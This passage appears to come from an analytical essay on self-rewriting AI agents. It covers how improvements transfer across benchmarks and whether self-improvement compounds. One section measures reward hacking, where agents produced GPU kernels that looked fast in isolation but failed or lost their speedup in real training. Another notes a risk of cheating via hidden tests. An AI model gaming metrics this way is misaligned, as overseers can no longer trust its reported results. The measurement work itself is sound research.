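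Narrow training can produce a gap between benchmark scores and real work, as the experiments with models fine-tuned for SWE-bench show. But we can't tell from a low success rate at work whether this has happened. Differences between kinds of work are more informative. Models write good reports and prove famous theorems but fail at simple drawings, so their abilities are very uneven. The deep account can explain some of this unevenness if poor vision or missing information prevents a general ability from showing. The contingent account explains it more directly, because developers have the most training material and the easiest ways to check answers in text, code and mathematics.

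A narrowing gap between benchmark scores and real work could also have several explanations. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen about sixfold, which could reflect a growing general ability, better scaffolds or developers buying large numbers of design tasks for practice. Researchers could learn more by giving models tasks they currently fail in ten occupations, along with all the missing information, several attempts and a person to choose the best result. If performance rose to a similar level in all ten, missing information and inconsistency would explain most of the gap. If it rose only in occupations for which developers had bought practice tasks, the remaining failures would be good evidence that the models' skills are narrow.

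## Transfer in agents that rewrite their own code

Transfer is hard to detect in commercial models when their training is undisclosed. This is much less of a problem with self-rewriting agents, which edit their own scaffolds and keep the edits that pass a test, usually one based on a benchmark score. The language model inside the agent, called the base model, keeps the same weights. Researchers know which tasks influenced the edits, so they can run the original and edited agents on a different benchmark with the same base model and attribute a consistent difference to the edits.

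### How the loop works

The loop usually starts with a simple coding agent. It may have one tool for running commands and another that can only view or replace a whole file. A controlling program runs the agent on a selection benchmark, a set of tasks whose scores determine which versions are kept. The agent, or a second model, reads the logs of the failures and proposes a change to the scaffold, such as a tool that replaces a single passage in a file. The agent makes the change in a copy of its own code, and the controlling program runs the copy on the same benchmark. If the copy scores well enough, later rounds can build on it.

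After 50 rounds of rewriting, the scaffold may look completely different, but the model inside it has gained no knowledge of Python or physics, so any improvement must come from using the same model better.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark score. It also kept an archive of every agent that could still edit code, including mediocre ones, because a later edit might make them good.

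In each round, the controlling program picks parents from the archive at random, with probabilities proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here s is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of working agents it has produced. An agent that scores 50% and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that scores 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick it.

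After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A version that kept no archive and always edited the latest agent reached 23.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. With o3-mini solving the exercises, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

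They then tested both winning agents under new conditions, with no further edits.

| Agent developed on | Tested on | Original agent | Edited agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
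| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent developed on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as much as the 16.5 points gained by the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the SWE-bench agent. Differences between the tasks may partly explain why transfer was weaker in that direction. A SWE-bench task often requires changes to several files in a large project, while a Polyglot exercise mostly requires writing one file, so tools for the harder SWE-bench tasks should also help with Polyglot.

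The base model may matter just as much. The edits from the Polyglot run doubled o3-mini's score but added barely a point, or about three of the 225 exercises, for either Claude model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 32.0% with the original scaffold, more than o3-mini scored with the improved one. The edits therefore seem to have fixed a problem that o3-mini had with the original tools and the Claude models did not. Judging by the starting score of 20.0%, the SWE-bench test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the weak transfer may come from the change of model as well as benchmark. The last two rows are weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the improvements carry over to other models.

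They also developed an agent on Polyglot's Python exercises alone. It did somewhat worse in the other languages than the agent developed on all six, but still far better than the original agent. This is near transfer, like the transfer between common and rare languages in MirrorCode.

The model that suggested improvements saw the benchmark's hidden tests, which could have encouraged cheating. Zhang and colleagues instructed it to suggest changes that would help with any project, and they found no memorised solutions when they inspected the edits. The large gain on Polyglot is better evidence against cheating, since solutions to SWE-bench tasks would not have helped there.

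### The Mendel Gödel Machine and its rival

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on a single failed task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that one failure is a poor guide because it may be peculiar to that task. Their system can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks and look for a fault they share, or compare two agents' attempts at the same task and adapt what the more successful one did.

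They use a simplified model to show why comparison should help. Suppose a scaffold has L features, each task needs k of them to work, and one faulty feature causes a failure. After one failed task, there are k suspects. If the same fault caused two failures, it must be among the features both tasks need, and the expected number of those is:

1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1)

With 100 features and five per task, a single failure leaves five possible causes, so an editor that picks one at random is right 20% of the time. Comparing two failures leaves an average of 1.16 possible causes, which raises the editor's accuracy to at least 86%. This assumes the failures have a common cause. If they don't, the comparison could lead the editor to a harmless feature. The model is about how quickly an agent improves, but it also gives a reason the improvements might transfer, since a fault that appears in two tasks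 is more likely to appear in a third.

Liu and colleagues compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which edits its code in response to single failures and chooses parent agents by how well their descendants have done. Both systems started from the same agent, used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had 200 task attempts on Polyglot in which to improve. Liu and colleagues then froze the resulting agents and tested them on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

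| Benchmark | Original agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (used for selection) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 27 points on Polyglot and almost nothing elsewhere. The contingent account would predict this, although here the separately acquired skill is in the scaffold rather than the weights. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42 points on Polyglot and between a quarter and a third as many on the other two benchmarks.

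Each benchmark in the table had only about 60 tasks. On the two held-out benchmarks combined, the Mendel agent solved 49 of 120 tasks and the original solved 35. That difference is about 1.9 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, though that is unlikely. The comparison between the two systems is weaker than that figure suggests, because Liu and colleagues could do only a few runs. A second run of each might produce a Huxley agent that transfers or a Mendel agent that doesn't.

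Agents from both systems also worked with other models. Both agents had improved on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen. When they were run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its score on the same tasks rose from 45.0% to 75.0% with the Mendel agent and to 70.0% with the Huxley agent. An edit can therefore work with many models but help with only one kind of task.

### AIDE² and research tasks

Most of these tests involve repairing or writing ordinary software. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their company, Weco AI, builds agents that are given code and a metric to improve, such as the accuracy of an image classifier. The agent edits the code, runs it, checks the score and repeats this until its budget runs out, then submits one solution.

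Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, an editing agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold and grades the new version, a, with this formula:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r(x_t)

T is the number of tasks, x_t is the solution the research agent submits for task t, and r is its private score on data the research agent never sees. The outer loop adopts a new version only if its grade g is higher than the best so far. Every version has the same budget for each task, so a higher grade can't come from a larger budget.

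Separating the public and private scores guards against overfitting. For example, if a rewrite raises the average public score from 0.70 to 0.80 by fitting the visible data more closely, but lowers the average private score from 0.68 to 0.65, the outer loop rejects it. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best version on the public score.

The selection benchmark combined three kinds of work: training machine-learning models, solving contest problems with no known perfect solution, and improving other agents' prompts and tools. Srikanth and colleagues chose this variety to favour general methods over tricks for particular tasks. The main run lasted eight days and covered 100 agents, the original and 99 proposed rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own agent, which people had developed over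 two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

In the main run, this fixed, human-built agent edited the research agent's code, so the research agent did not, strictly speaking, rewrite itself. Srikanth and colleagues also let an improved agent take over the editing, but the results were inconclusive.

The seven accepted rewrites added about 0.011 each on average. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so some rewrites may have been accepted by luck. Picking the highest of many noisy grades also tends to overstate the winner's quality. AIDE² had four tests outside the loop, which don't have this problem. The table gives each average with its standard error.

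| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| After step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

ALE-Bench uses contest problems, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions and FML-Bench uses research code. All three resemble parts of the selection benchmark but share no tasks with it. The final agent outperforms the original on each, by well more than the margin of error. It is clearly better than the human-built agent on ALE-Bench and about equal to it on FML-Bench.

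After step 47, AIDE² accepted two more rewrites, at steps 63 and 85. They raised the ALE-Bench result again but made no clear difference on the other three benchmarks. The earlier rewrites had helped on almost every benchmark, but these two may have helped only with contest-style problems.

### The weather forecasting task

WeatherBench 2 is the furthest of the four tests from the selection benchmark, which contained neither weather nor physics simulation. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting program, and the score is how much their changes improved its forecasts of pressure, temperature and wind. Both improved agents found the same family of changes to the numerical method in all three attempts. The original agent and the human-built one each found a comparable solution in at most one attempt.

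So the original agent may already have been able to find this solution, just not reliably. The rewrites made success routine, as reinforcement learning often does. Since the whole benchmark is a single task, we can't tell from it how often the improved agents would do this well in unfamiliar sciences.

The transfer was also far in only some respects. The subject was new, but the job was still to change code, run it and try to raise a number. No one tested whether the same scaffold helps with work that usually has no such number, such as a legal brief or a building plan.

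### Less reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving the aim behind it. A loop that selects agents by score could easily encourage this, so Srikanth and colleagues checked for it on a kind of task the selection benchmark didn't include. The agents had to write faster versions of kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Each agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernel into a real training program.

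A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. For example, a kernel that ran three times as fast alone but only 1.1 times as fast in training would count. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% after step 47 and 32% after step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

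These percentages come from 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the fall is from about 21 cases to 12. That suggests a real effect, but it could still be chance. The cause may be a note that AIDE² added to every prompt for writing code, with a reminder that a private test will score the solution and an instruction to prefer robust approaches. If so, hiding the private scores produced a habit that was also useful elsewhere. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the change.

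### What the useful edits do

The original AIDE² agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. This often meant polishing one idea long after it had stopped improving. The final agent chooses among five strategies, such as cautious changes or an aggressive rewrite. In most steps it uses a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form picks the strategy with the highest value of:

average score + √(2 ln N / n)

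N is the total number of steps so far, and n is how many times the agent has used that strategy. Suppose that after 40 steps one strategy has averaged 0.6 over 30 uses and another has averaged 0.5 over four. Their values are about 1.10 and 1.86, so the agent tries the second. Every five steps, it also continues the best solution found so far under a different strategy, which lets it change approach without losing good work.

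The original agent also put its entire history into nearly every prompt. The final agent instead uses a short summary, plus up to three recurring error messages if at least 15% of its attempts have failed with errors. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the original's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts let the agent make more attempts within the same budget. They also prevented a failure in which the original agent's prompts outgrew the model's context window and ended the run.

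These edits don't refer to contest problems or image classifiers. They address problems that arise in other tasks too, since any long search can get stuck on one idea and any agent that keeps a full record will eventually run out of room. The Darwin Gödel Machine made similar edits to itself, learning to view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts before choosing the best. Programmers need to do these things in both Python and Rust. An edit that recognised Django's error messages might raise a SWE-bench score just as much but would be useless on most other projects.

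Some of the edits that survived have no effect. The final AIDE² agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution because of one lucky score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed the agent's choice. Another edit fixed a scoring script that failed every test case when one of them crashed, which could have raised the grade on that task without making the agent better at research. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the scaffold produce the gains, so the evidence that the search and memory edits helped is mostly that they suit the tests on which the agent improved.

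### Improvement without scores

If the useful edits are so general, an agent might not need a benchmark to find them. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* with a system called ELITE. In each round, a language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one in a separate copy of its current code. It then compares the seven copies, works out which changes are compatible and writes a new version that combines the best of them. Automatic checks confirm that the new version runs and can use its tools. ELITE receives no information about how well any version solves benchmark tasks.

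In one round, for example, one copy learned to report a failed command's error code but froze when the command produced a very long output. Another could read all 100,000 lines of output but left out the error code. The combined version could read the long output and report the error code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley systems, all starting from the same agent with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Darwin and Huxley used scores on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their edits and were then tested on the same 60 tasks. For ELITE, all three benchmarks were held out. The last two rows of the table show variants of ELITE that keep one of the seven copies in each round instead of combining them. One keeps the copy with the highest score on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the other uses a language model to choose.

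| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| One copy, chosen by score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| One copy, chosen by a model | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |

ELITE came close to the other two systems on SWE-bench Pro without using any scores, and it was the only one of the three to improve clearly on the other two benchmarks. It cost about $8 per run, compared with $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and $30 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, because it didn't have to run hundreds of tasks.

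ELITE also differs from its rivals in combining several changes per round, so its results alone don't show that scores make agents narrow. The last two rows separate these explanations better, because both variants generate seven copies and differ only in how the winner is chosen. Choosing by score added 8.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark the scores came from. It made no detectable difference on the other two, adding 2 points on SWE-bench Verified and subtracting 2 on Polyglot, which is one task out of 50 in each case. Combining the changes seems to have helped transfer more than removing the scores did, but this is tentative because each variant had only one run.

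The generality therefore more likely comes from the base model than from the benchmark. The base model was trained on a lot of text about good programming tools and can recognise an obvious weakness in an agent's code. ELITE's prompts also include an instruction to avoid anything specific to a benchmark, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompts contain a similar one, so the wording alone can't explain the difference in transfer.

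ELITE does need its automatic checks. Without them, its agents ended up below the original on all three benchmarks, at 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3%. Even with the checks, a new version sometimes solved fewer tasks than its parent, and ELITE could not detect the decline. Scores are also more useful when there is no written advice to follow. Reading the code can show that a tool should report errors, but it can hardly show how often a search should switch strategies.

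Gains of more than 25 points on SWE-bench Pro probably exaggerate how much any of the systems improved. In the first successful round of one ELITE run, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from the original agent's 60.0%, although each had a different single improvement. Six separate ideas are unlikely to have been worth about 20 points each. The original agent may have had a weakness that many different edits happened to reduce, or its starting score may have been low by chance.

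### Why the studies disagree about transfer

The Darwin Gödel Machine transferred well from SWE-bench to Polyglot in its original experiment but not at all in Ren and colleagues' rerun. They may have tuned it less carefully than their own system, ELITE, as people tend to do with rival systems. But five people who worked on ELITE also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which did no better, and both Gödel machines gained more on SWE-bench Pro than ELITE did.

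A more likely reason is the higher starting point. In 2025, the original agent solved 14.2% of Polyglot with o3-mini, and basic improvements to its tools could double that. The rerun used a much stronger model, which started at 64.0% with similarly basic tools, so poor tools were evidently holding it back less. The results with Qwen-3.7-Plus, a weaker model in these tests, partly fit this explanation. Both rivals gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified with it, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8 on Polyglot. ELITE still did best on both benchmarks, but by smaller margins.

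Variety in the selection benchmark may also improve transfer. The Darwin and Huxley systems each used one kind of coding task in the rerun, while AIDE² used three kinds of research task and produced edits that worked on all four outside benchmarks. In training experiments, models trained on more varied tasks also tend to transfer better. But AIDE² also hid its private scores from the agent under test, and nobody has separated the effects of these two choices. Running AIDE² on contest problems alone would be a simple way to test the effect of variety.

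Small task sets add to the uncertainty. Ren and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek runs of the three main systems three times and got similar results each time, so luck in the rewriting probably doesn't explain ELITE's lead. But the repeats all used the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, drawn from only two software projects, Django and Sphinx, so an edit that happened to suit Sphinx would look like a general improvement in every run.

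### How much the base model contributes

A scaffold can greatly affect what a model achieves. With the original tools of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks, slightly less than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the improved tools it solved 59.5%, although the model itself was no better at programming. The original scaffold had prevented it from using most of its ability.

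With the final AIDE² scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench. Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 with the original scaffold and the same budget of $20 per attempt. But the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's results on MLE-Bench. A strong model may already do some of what a scaffold adds, such as trying a different approach when it gets stuck.

Much of the improvement in these experiments may therefore come from removing obstacles that a good human-built scaffold wouldn't have had. Ren and colleagues also applied ELITE to mini-swe-agent, an established but deliberately small scaffold, running Claude Opus 5.5. The score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 70% to 78%. In Liu and Han's tests, which covered nearly the whole benchmark, the same model passed about 93% of tasks with other scaffolds. The 50 tasks may be harder than average, but the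 gap suggests that even the improved agent wasn't making full use of the model's ability.

A few hundred lines of new code could help in a field as remote as weather forecasting because the fixed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, already had the necessary knowledge of numerical methods. The AIDE² scaffold contains no meteorology. It made Gemini try more approaches and keep the best result. The same edits would probably have achieved very little with a model that had no knowledge of physics. These scaffold edits can raise scores in many fields at once, as the deep account predicts for a shared ability, but only in fields where the base model already has the relevant knowledge.

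## Whether self-improvement gains compound

The self-rewriting agents in these experiments got better at fixing bugs, solving contest problems and improving a weather forecast. To keep improving, they also need to be good at finding useful changes to their own code. Gains compound only if each improvement makes later ones larger or easier to find. If an agent solves twice as many bug reports as before but is no better at choosing its next edit, its next round of editing will go no better than the last, and probably worse, because it has already made the easiest improvements.

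A coding agent needs overlapping skills to do its tasks and to improve itself, because editing its scaffold is also programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this overlap. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the overlap needn't exist in other fields, since an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at modifying its own code. Even in programming the overlap is incomplete. An agent fixing a reported bug has a description of what is wrong, but an agent editing its own scaffold first has to work out why it fails.

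### A simple model

This model is only an illustration. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of ability, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is:

total = 10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is 0.6, the gains are 10, 6, 3.6 and so on, and the total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25 but never passes it. If r is 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total grows without limit. If r is exactly 1, every round adds 10.

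| Rounds | r = 0.6 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.6 | 30 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 100 | 159.4 |
| 30 | 25.0 | 300 | 1,644.9 |

Ability rises in every column, so a rising score is not evidence of compounding. After three rounds, the totals for r = 1 and r = 1.1 differ by only 3.1 points, which would be too small to detect above the noise in many benchmarks. Researchers therefore need either a long series of rounds or a direct test of whether the improved agent is better at making further improvements.

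### What raises or lowers r

The value of r is the product of two factors, a and b. Each round multiplies the agent's skill at finding improvements by a, and multiplies the size of the remaining improvements, for an agent of unchanged skill, by b. If each round makes the agent 20% better at improving itself and the remaining improvements 30% smaller, r is 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, and the gains shrink. With the same b, the agent would have to get at least 43% better at improving itself each round to keep the gains from shrinking.

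The first factor, a, depends on how much the agent's skill at tasks carries over to skill at improving itself. If a rewrite helps the agent search for both solutions to contest problems and edits to its own code, a is above 1. If it helps only with contest problems, a is 1.

The second factor is usually below 1, because people and programs tend to find the easy improvements first. In the main AIDE² run, the same human-built agent did all the editing, so a was fixed at 1. Srikanth and colleagues report that the loop accepted five rewrites in the first half of the run, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39 and 47, and two in the second half, at steps 63 and 85. We would expect this pattern if improvements were getting harder to find, although seven rewrites are too few to be sure. Improvements also get harder to find in human research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling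 the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Noise in selection lowers r further. Suppose 100 rewrites have no effect, and each grade contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.005. The highest of the 100 grades will be about 0.0125 too high, which is slightly more than the average gain from an accepted rewrite in AIDE². The loop would then adopt a useless rewrite and compare every later version with its inflated grade, so it would usually reject a real improvement of 0.01. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance can derail the rest of the search in this way.

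Finally, once the benchmark used to select new versions is saturated, progress stops even if the agent could still improve. The Mendel Gödel Machine ended with 93.2% on about 60 Polyglot tasks, which left roughly four unsolved. A later version twice as good at programming could gain at most those four tasks, while a version with one lucky run might gain two, so it would be hard to tell from the scores which to keep.

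### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues directly tested whether self-improvement gains compound. They reason that gains can accelerate only if an evolved agent runs the self-improvement loop better than the agent that discovered it, and they call the comparison between the two agents an ignition test.

Srikanth and colleagues started six new runs of 50 steps each, all from the agent that AIDE² had produced at step 47. That evolved agent also did the editing in three of the runs, and the company's human-built agent did it in the other three. The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. The runs with the evolved editor reached roughly their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others. They consider both comparisons inconclusive because there were only three runs of each kind and the results varied a lot.

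Matching the human-built agent is a respectable result. But if the evolved editor is only as good as the one it replaces, then *a* is about 1, and progress will still fade as improvements get harder to find.

The runs may also have finished with similar grades because they were all approaching the best that any scaffold could do on those tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the model inside the agents being graded. The main run, which continued from the same agent with the human-built editor, finished at 0.778. If they were near that limit, even a much better editor could not have finished much higher, and the number of steps it took would be more informative than the final grade. The editor's scaffold may also matter little. In the main run the editor used Claude Opus 4.7, and a model that strong may choose good edits with either scaffold.

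Nobody used the original, unimproved agent as the editor. If the run with that agent had finished at 0.75, for example, we would know that the improved agent had learned a good deal about editing agents in the first 47 steps, even though it had only caught up with the human-built one. If the run had also finished at 0.78, we would conclude that the improved agent had probably learned nothing about editing agents in those steps.

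### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people analyses the agent's failures and specifies what to change. The agent can rewrite its tools but not that procedure. *Hyperagents* removes this restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including its own code. Both parts start out very simple. The task agent makes a single call to a language model. The meta agent gets the program's code, the results of earlier versions, the number of rounds left and an instruction to change any part of the program.

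Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues' program keeps an archive of earlier versions. In their main experiments, the program could not change the language models' weights, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing which version to edit next.

They first ran the system on Polyglot, where its median score on the full benchmark over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained about as much, so making the procedure editable brought no clear advantage in coding. They then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other kinds of task at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a machine-learning paper, and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. The robot had to walk forward during the rounds, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores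 on held-out tasks.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the unadapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but its lead over the version people had adapted to these tasks was not statistically significant. In the robot test, Hyperagents' reward functions almost always made the robot jump, while the adapted version's reward functions often only made it stand tall.

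The gain in judging papers is much smaller than the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 suggests. Tossing a coin would predict half of the acceptance decisions correctly, but the initial agent scored 0.0 because it failed to give its answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning to use that format. A reviewing agent that other researchers had built by hand scored 0.630.

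### Testing the improver in a new field

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents in general. They took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to improve a task agent that started with a score of 0.0. The meta agents could not change themselves during those rounds, so any difference between them came from what they had learned earlier.

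| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had also done well on tasks involving papers and robots, but they gained nothing in the new field. These results are the best direct evidence so far that an agent can get better at improving agents, and that this skill transfers to another kind of task.

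The evolved meta agents had given themselves a tracker that recorded every version's scores and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta agent noted that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63%, but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was 61% accurate and more balanced. It planned to combine the two. Keeping such notes is as useful for grading mathematics as for reviewing papers, which may be why the meta agents transferred.

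However, the comparison probably exaggerates how much better the evolved meta agents were. The task agent again started at 0.0 because of its output format, and in most runs the original meta agent didn't fix the format within 50 rounds. A meta agent that does fix it gets a large gain at once, because some of the task agent's answers will be right once they are readable. Zhang and colleagues could separate this gain from other improvements by starting every run from a task agent that already used the correct format.

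In a longer experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gains compound by running the full system, now with editable meta agents, on mathematics grading for 200 rounds. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original agent. The difference was not statistically significant.

After 200 rounds, the original agent had almost caught up with the evolved hyperagents, which should have drawn further ahead every round if *a* were well above 1. They also ended only 0.01 above their level in the 50-round experiment. This looks like a head start followed by fading gains, as with *r* below 1. A ceiling could produce the same pattern, since the best hand-built grader scored only 0.670, and an evolved meta agent that started from that grader raised the score to 0.700. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results do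 not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### The argument against fixed objectives

Some researchers think that having a fixed objective at all is a deeper problem than noise or a low ceiling. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), where they evolved small neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. An ordinary search kept the robots that ended up closest to the exit. In a maze with a dead end near the exit, it favoured robots that drove into the dead end and discarded those that had started on the longer route to the exit.

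Their alternative, called novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, neighbour i)

Here x is the robot's final position, and the sum covers the k nearest final positions of other robots, past and present. A robot therefore gets a higher value for stopping where few others have stopped. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while the ordinary search found it in three.

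Lehman and Stanley argue that ambitious goals often resemble this maze, because the steps that lead to them don't look like progress. Engineers developed the vacuum tube for radio and telephone equipment long before anyone used it in an electronic computer. A search that scored inventions by their resemblance to a computer would have discarded the vacuum tube.

Edward Hughes and colleagues extended the argument to advanced AI in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They define a system as open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if, after the observer has studied a fixed number of them, the error in predicting later ones keeps reaching new highs. They are learnable if the error in predicting any given later product falls as the observer studies more of the earlier ones. Television static isn't learnable,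 because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame. A fixed collection of data eventually stops being novel, because a good enough observer will have learned everything in it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that training on fixed data can't lead to superhuman intelligence on its own, and that a system must keep producing new problems and solutions.

The experiments with self-rewriting agents support part of this. The Darwin and hyperagent systems did far worse without their archives of earlier versions. But AIDE² kept improving even though its editor always worked on the best version so far, so an archive isn't always necessary. None of these experiments tests the stronger claim that lasting progress requires a system to invent its own problems, because people chose the tasks in all of them. Zhang and colleagues name the fixed set of tasks as one of the main limits on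 their system and suggest generating new tasks that adapt to the agent's abilities.

Novelty is also a better guide in a maze than in programming. A maze has a limited number of places to stop, so a search that tries to reach all of them will eventually find the exit. But because a new program can differ from earlier ones in endless useless ways, researchers have used language models to judge which new tasks would interest a person. The models learned that judgment from human writing, so such a system still depends partly on people.

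### Harder benchmarks supplied by people

One reply to this argument is that developers don't work with a fixed objective. When a benchmark saturates, people supply a harder one, so there is no final benchmark. Some individual objectives also take a very long time to saturate. Mathematics always has more unsolved problems, and a program can often be made a little faster.

This is a good answer to the claim that progress must stop, but people still have to notice that a benchmark is saturated, decide which ability matters next, write tasks that measure it and check that the grading is sound. Checking the grading is hard even for specialists, as the many flawed tasks in SWE-bench Pro show. An agent that improves by working through successive benchmarks has automated its improvement on each one, but it still depends on people to choose which abilities to improve.

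Progress also slows if agents saturate benchmarks faster than people can build them. If a team needs six months to build a benchmark and agents saturate it in three, the self-improvement loop has no usable test for half of the time, unless more teams build benchmarks in parallel or AI systems help to build them. Measurement already seems to be falling behind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

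### The capabilities index in November 2026

Leading AI companies run a much larger loop than any of these experiments, using current models to help people build the next ones. If the gains compound, progress should speed up.

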